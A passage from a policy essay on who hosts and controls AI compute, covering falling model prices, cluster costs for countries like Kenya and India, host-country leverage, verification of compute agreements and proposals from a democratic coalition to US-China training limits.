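- At 0.04 cents each, they would cost about $15 million.

The equipment for a 1 GW cluster in Kenya would cost $23 billion. Hosting a cluster for ordinary uses of AI, such as tutoring, translation and drafting letters, would make no sense because buying these services from abroad is so much cheaper.

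The 13-fold figure is an average, and prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. The rate starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because the first developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower average decline of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Even a fivefold yearly decline would cut the price of today's models by a factor of 625 in four years.

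Open-weight models help keep prices down, because any company with suitable chips can offer the same model. The best ones come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, and are cheap and only some months behind the best American models. A government that distrusts both American and Chinese companies can run one of these models on its own servers, where neither the developer nor the developer's government sees the questions. It still has to check how the model behaves, since a developer can train in political bias or, in principle, flaws that are hard to find.

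### What widens the gap

The price is falling for a fixed level of performance, but people keep wanting AI to do more work. An agent is a model that works on a task for minutes or hours, calling itself and other programs many times. Suppose one task takes 1,000 times as much computing as an exam question. At 0.04 cents a question, the task would cost 40 cents. If the ten million Kenyans each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the yearly bill would be about $15 billion, nearly half the government's budget.

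If prices fall 13-fold a year, the agent's task would cost as little as the question does now in 2.7 years, or in about four and a half years at the slower 4.7-fold rate. Forty cents is still very little for a task that would otherwise take an accountant or programmer an hour, so companies in poorer countries will use agents where they replace paid work. These companies will find it harder to use thousands of agents on one research problem, and the richest users are likely to gain their largest lead there.

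That difference can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarter's rate, it spends as much as the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in about ten days.

Users who can afford the best models may still be unable to get access to them. The leading developers have models that they haven't released, and they offer some others only to approved organisations because of the damage criminals could do with them. A bank or hospital in a small country may struggle to get approval, although attackers could still use an open-weight model against it. Developers also use their own models before releasing them publicly, which gives them, and perhaps their governments, a head start over subscribers.

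Open-weight models have a similar weakness, because a downloaded copy stays the same while newer models improve. Its information about laws, medicines and software flaws goes out of date unless someone updates it or connects it to current sources. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, users could keep the old models but would fall further behind every month. On Roodman and Bye's average, someone using a two-year-old model could pay about 170 times as much as someone using a new one for the same result.

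### Is cheap use enough?

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that India should spend less on chips and more on data. Compute subsidies take more than 40% of the AI mission's allocation, and in Sahdev's view they mostly give India computing power a few years sooner, because companies elsewhere will make it cheaper anyway. Nobody else has the same reason as India to collect good text and speech in the country's many languages.

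Sahdev is right about the cost of a given capability but less so about the cost of chips. Rental prices per chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and the memory shortage will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Still, the argument for data holds up well because adapting an existing model takes little computing. A team can fine-tune an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars if it has a good dataset in the target language, which extra chips can't replace.

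The opposing view is that users without their own compute depend on their suppliers for continued access. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as evidence that decisions made abroad can restrict access. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes an emerging three-tier world order in which control of computing brings political power. Lehdonvirta has compared countries that produce compute with oil producers, which have long had an outsized influence on other states.

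Oil is a useful but incomplete comparison. An oil importer that loses its supplier runs out of fuel once its reserves are gone, but a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it for years, as long as it has working chips and electricity. However, the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of oil, which comes from dozens of countries. Almost all of the best chips come from Taiwan. *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, published by the Indian government's Digital India, notes that one country makes most of the chips in the government's scheme.

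Hosting chips therefore reduces dependence on foreign suppliers but doesn't end it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how companies now sell sovereignty as a product. A government that buys such a package may get a nominally national data centre but still rely on the seller for chips, software and repairs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. Almost no country can achieve full control, so in practice governments must choose which services to protect and how well.

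The sensible choice for most countries is to buy AI services for ordinary use from abroad, preferably from more than one supplier, and keep a modest reserve of chips at home for services that must not stop. At New Carlisle's cost per H100e, 1,000 H100s would cost about $43 million, or 0.13% of Kenya's budget. They could run about sixty copies of a trillion-parameter model, each serving many people at once. That would be enough to keep tax offices, hospitals and emergency services working if a foreign supplier withdrew, but not to give everyone in the country an agent. The chips would need replacing every few years, and the models much more often.

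## What the distribution of compute means for governance

A government that hosts a large cluster can tax it, inspect it and switch it off, but can't make a supplier send new chips or an owner run a particular model. The United States is the main exception, because it is home to most of the world's compute and most of the companies that own it. A few governments could therefore agree on rules for AI and check compliance fairly easily, but most others would have little say in the rules.

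### What a host can do

A host country has the most leverage before construction starts, when it can still refuse a permit or attach conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can require cloud companies to work with local partners and keep certain data in the country. They also argue that a government can regulate and inspect a company more easily when it has invested in the country than when it serves customers from another continent.

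A country that hosts a large cluster could collect substantial tax revenue from it. At the Carnegie model's chip prices, a 1 GW site would earn about $24 billion in its first year at full capacity, so a 1% levy on revenue would raise about $240 million. A tax on profits might raise much less, because the owner could rent the chips to its parent company at a low price and report the profit elsewhere. Electricity use is easier to measure than profit, and a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise up to $88 million a year.

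Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this money may become essential to public finances. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, income will move from wages to company profits. A country that hosts none of the companies or data centres would then lose part of its tax base with nothing to replace it.

A foreign mining company usually loses some bargaining power with the host country once it has dug the mine, because it can't move the mine. A host country gains less bargaining power over a data centre, because most of the cost is computing equipment, which the owner replaces every four years or so. If the host raises taxes sharply in the third year, the owner may install the next set of chips in another country and leave the building empty by the fifth.

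### What a host can't control

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, which would be largely foreign-operated. The Kenyan government wouldn't automatically control the models Microsoft trained there. The hardware would still come from abroad, and any model running on it would fall behind without regular updates from its developer.

Malaysia shows how a host country can lose leverage. It approves the data centres, but under its November 2026 rule, the US government decides which non-American companies may bring leading chips into them and how much compute any operator may rent to Chinese customers.

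Malaysia could retaliate by refusing permits to American companies, but they can still import chips more easily than other owners. If Malaysia refused to help enforce the rule, it would risk the trade penalties that the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened.

The United States still needs Malaysia's cooperation. American officials can't inspect a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and Malaysian customs officers can open shipments that American officials never see. A host country in this position will probably gain more by bargaining over its cooperation, as Singapore is doing, than by threatening the data centres.

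### The comparison with OPEC

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI infrastructure could gain power similar to that of the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would probably be enough to cause real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. Europe 2031 similarly argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share.

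Unlike oil left in the ground, unused computing time cannot be sold later, and an idle chip keeps losing value. The chip's owner would bear most of that loss, but the host country would lose taxes, local services and probably its next investor.

The world's compute also grows much faster than its oil production. If a share *s* of it goes offline and the rest grows *g*-fold a year, the total returns to its old level after:

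years to recover = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

Europe 2031 estimates that the world's compute is currently growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the world would replace a loss of 5% of its compute in 24 days. At the 1.25-fold annual growth it forecasts by 2031, replacing that share would take 12 weeks. Losing a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi from a world total of 300 GW would set the world back about four weeks at the slower rate.

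Losing the site would still leave total compute lower than it would otherwise have been, and a chip shortage would leave little spare capacity to take over the work. The damage would be greatest if one developer did much of its computing there. A host's leverage is therefore mostly over its own tenants. Abu Dhabi, for example, could do far more damage to OpenAI than to the AI market as a whole.

OPEC's members have a large share of world oil supply and state ownership of it, advantages that most countries that host compute lack. They pump roughly a third of the world's crude oil, mostly through state companies. All the countries outside the United States and China together host about 18% of the world's compute, and American companies probably own much of it.

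The makers of chips and chipmaking equipment are more like the oil exporters. The Netherlands has no large cluster, but nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more American-made chips. This pressure works slowly because existing chips keep running, and a European embargo would also reduce Europe's own supply.

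### If the host, the owner and the user disagree

An American company could own a cluster in Norway and rent part of it to an Indian hospital group. During a trade dispute, the US government could order the company to stop serving the hospitals while the Norwegian government orders it to continue.

The company would probably obey Washington, because most of its other data centres are in the United States and it needs American permission for many of its exports. It could lock the hospitals out remotely within minutes. Norway could fine the company or cut the power, but neither would bring the service back.

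Norway could also seize the building, but by then the company could have deleted its models or moved them abroad. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second can send a trillion-parameter model in about 13 minutes. Norway would be left with the chips, which could run open-weight models for the hospitals, but it would have trouble getting them repaired or replaced. The seizure could also deter other foreign investors.

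A host country can usually stop work at a cluster on its territory, but it will often lose a dispute with the owner over keeping the work going. If Norway wanted the work to stop, it could cut the grid connection or send police to shut down the on-site generators, and the owner could do little about it at that site.

| Party | What it can do within hours | What it can do over months |
|---|---|---|
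| Host government | Cut the power or close the site | Raise taxes, withdraw permits or seize the building |
| Chip owner | Lock out a user, or move or delete a model | Put its next chips in another country |
| Owner's home government | Give the owner orders | Block replacement chips |
| User | Switch to a backup, if it has one | Sue, or find another supplier |

A host can improve its chances by negotiating before it approves the site. It could require the owner to reserve some capacity for public services, train local staff to run it and leave a copy of an agreed model with a third party. These terms are a small burden for the owner at that stage, but they would be very hard to get during a crisis.

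Armed forces have the most to lose from this kind of dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a foreign provider might slow or cut off a military's access when it is needed most. A country that trains and runs its defence models at home keeps control of the models and the data, although it still needs foreign chips.

### Fewer parties and fewer places to check

The concentration of compute makes it easier to restrict dangerous uses of AI. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so an agreement between the two governments could cover about 82% of the total, and more if it also bound American companies abroad. Five companies own most of the chips, and one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading processors.

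Compute is also easier to track than the other things AI needs, since data and ideas can cross a border unnoticed and a gigawatt of hardware can't. A check on an agreement might work like this:

1. Chipmakers report how many chips they have sold and to whom.
2. Owners declare where the chips are.
3. Analysts search satellite images and electricity records for undeclared sites.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips.
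5. Operators show the inspectors records of which chips worked together, and for how long.

The number of sites inspectors would have to visit depends heavily on how large the sites are. If the world had 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030, inspectors would have to visit 300 sites of 1 GW each or 30,000 sites of 10 MW each.

It is already possible to find large sites, but not to count the chips inside them from a distance. In Cottier and Bye's satellite estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, the upper bound is nearly four times the lower. Inspectors would have to go inside to get a useful count. They would also need to see how the chips were used, which is harder because the records may contain trade secrets and an operator could falsify them.

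Another problem is that some chips have already disappeared from official records. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity to slightly more than all of it. An agreement that started from today's sales records would therefore miss enough compute for a serious training programme. This gap would matter less after several years if smuggling stopped, because older chips wear out and become outdated.

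### Dispersed and underground sites

Companies may spread training over several locations to get enough power, as Pilz and colleagues predicted. Governments may disperse or bury sites to protect them from attack, as the UAE has reportedly considered doing.

An underground site still needs cooling equipment, which satellites can often see. But an operator could cool the site with river water or put the cooling towers some distance away, which would make it harder to estimate how many chips the site held.

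Inspectors inside a site can check its chip count against its electricity meter. A site drawing 100 MW should have 40,000 to 50,000 leading AI chips. If the operator shows inspectors only 30,000, there may be another hall they haven't seen. The check is less reliable if the site has its own generators, and inspectors would then have to examine its fuel deliveries too.

Military secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to inspecting underground data centres than the rock around them. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into a site full of defence computers. A government that builds underground to survive missiles may have no wish to cheat, but from the outside its site looks much like one built for cheating.

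Dispersed sites that train one model together are harder to hide than sites that only answer users' requests or generate training data, because joint training needs unusually large fibre links. An agreement that limited the training of new models would therefore be easier to check than one that limited how many copies of a model a country could run.

Verification and protection from attack also conflict. Inspectors need a list of sites, which an enemy could also use to choose targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect data centres to become more tempting military targets as they gain value, and the Iranian strikes reached Amazon sites in Bahrain as well as the UAE. The largest campuses are easy to find anyway, so declaring them reveals little. Governments will be much more reluctant to declare smaller sites that do military work.

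### Who has a say

The Oxford researchers count only 32 countries with data centres that specialise in AI, which leaves about 160 of the United Nations' 193 members without one. An agreement between the United States and China might protect those countries from some dangers, but they would have no vote on which dangers it covered or what they gave up in return.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that host countries will have a substantial say over which safety tests developers must run and which uses are allowed, though less than the home countries of the leading developers. This may overstate the influence of smaller hosts, because a developer that dislikes one country's tests can train the model elsewhere. Only a host with a large share of the developer's compute can make that expensive.

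Countries without clusters can have other sources of influence. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever their chips are, and access to a large market can give companies a reason to comply. A country with rare minerals or a vital factory also has something to bargain with. Small, poor countries usually have neither a large market nor these assets.

Concentration also removes checks on the governments and companies that have the compute. Authoritarian governments have always needed workers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that AI could make such governments less dependent on both and make surveillance cheaper. The same could happen in a democracy whose government or largest companies had far more AI than anyone who might oppose them. Courts and elections would still limit them, but those institutions also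 rely on people being able to refuse orders.

The case for concentration depends on whether the governments that control the compute will accept limits on themselves. An agreement between two governments is easier to reach than one among 193, but also easier to abandon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial model for including other countries. Most states promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could offer countries without clusters access to compute or models in exchange for similar promises.

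### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host and govern most advanced AI together. They propose an informal network whose members would speed up checks on each other's investments, share safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. The United States could also give members better access to chips on negotiated terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the Gulf states are no substitute for this network, partly because the Gulf states together generated only about 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 TWh in India.

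The argument that a clear democratic lead in compute would make AI safer, because democracies would feel less pressure to cut corners, is doubtful. The United States already hosts about seven times as much compute as China, but its companies still compete hard with one another. An open attempt by democracies to dominate the supply chain would also give China a reason to move faster and to distrust any limits they proposed later.

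American policy includes only parts of this plan. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative aims to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, as the Financial Times reported and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) summarised.

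These agreements are mainly about supply chains, and access to chips doesn't depend on whether a country is a democracy. Brazilian and Indonesian companies need licences for leading AI chips, while the UAE's government does not. Allies may also hesitate to tie themselves more closely to a country that has changed its export rules five times since 2022.

### Exporting complete American systems

The United States is also selling partners complete AI systems. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its export programme on 16 November. Each group had to offer hardware, data, models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. *National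 SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026) describes a new centre as the main national gateway for these exports.

A package of chips, models and software could suit a government that has money but few engineers. But it makes the buyer dependent on one group of American companies, so a single dispute could affect all three. Buying the parts separately takes more work but makes it easier to replace a supplier.

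In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, and warned against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, makes such approvals more likely. Companies can now apply for help with single deals without offering a complete system, which sounds much like ordinary export promotion.

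Some of the largest sales come from separate agreements with individual governments. In November, the United States agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At the first Colossus's hardware cost per megawatt, $20 billion would equip almost 900 MW. The agreement allows enough exports for Qatar to become a significant host, though it would still have to order the chips and build data centers for them.

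### Pooling by middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on Washington or Beijing could share the cost of their own clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention the joint venture between France and the UAE, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's call for middle powers to work together. If eight governments split the cost of a 1 GW cluster equally, each would pay about $4 billion. Norway's state fund, worth roughly $1.8 trillion, could pay for the whole cluster with less than 2% of its money.

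For countries sharing a cluster, money is a smaller problem than scale and control. A 1 GW cluster would be well behind the frontier in 2030, and its owners would have to agree on where to build it, who would use it first and which model to train. They would also need chips made in Taiwan, often to American designs, and American export law would still apply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that such groups would lack the scale to compete with China, or would tie democracies to partners with different values.

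Even without the world's largest cluster, a shared pool of compute would be useful as insurance against losing a foreign supplier, and it could give its members' researchers a place to test models independently.

The EU's gigafactories, whose first bids were due on 3 December 2026, are the most developed example, though they will be separate sites rather than one large cluster. Europe 2031 points out that more compute in Europe probably wouldn't increase the world's total, because chipmakers are already working close to their limits. In its ambitious scenario, about nine percentage points of Europe's gain come from the American share. The United States would have to sell Europe chips that American companies also want, and Europe's control of chipmaking equipment would help most in securing those sales.

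### Wider access through the United Nations

The United Nations is the only one of these forums where every country has a seat. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, which is planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity.

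A $3 billion fund could build a site of about 94 MW at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt. Renting chips instead would spread the benefit more widely. Split equally among the 161 countries without a specialised AI data centre, the fund would give each about $19 million, enough for 9.3 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. India had approved about the same amount for 237 projects by August. An allocation of this size would make a real difference to universities in a small country, but the fund would then be spent.

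The UN has no chips and can't make anyone sell them. Money for a UN fund would have to come largely from the same governments and companies that already dominate AI, and they could attach conditions to it. Chips in India's shared pool are sitting idle, so a fund that paid for training, data and technical staff as well as computing time would probably achieve more than one that focused on the number of chips.

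China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is another option for developing countries. Joining could give them technology and a say in AI governance, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the organization as part of China's effort to shape the global order for AI.

### Limits on large training runs

The most ambitious proposal is for the United States and China to limit training itself. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents.

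The second threshold follows from the first, because 16 H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A developer with an unmonitored cluster therefore couldn't easily break the limit, whereas Colossus 2 could reach it in 34 minutes. By 2025, developers had already trained at least 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, so the agreement would stop the industry's current work as well as its future plans.

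Such a low threshold would make inspection very difficult, because sixteen chips fit in a single rack and thousands of universities and companies have that many. A higher threshold would be easier to check but would make it easier to train dangerous models while staying under it, especially as better training methods get more out of the same compute. The two governments would also need other countries to join, because the 18% of compute outside their borders was already about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025.

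The United States and China would also struggle to agree on fair limits. An equal limit on the size of each training run would restrict American developers more, because they have far more chips that they could otherwise use for larger runs. A freeze on each country's total compute would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept it.

The talks between Washington and Beijing are still much more modest. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered the steps important. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and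 competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Outsiders would find that promise almost impossible to check, because the same weapon can operate with or without a person's approval.

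None of these steps limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still build some of the trust that inspections would need, if both sides use it. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would have to tell the other.
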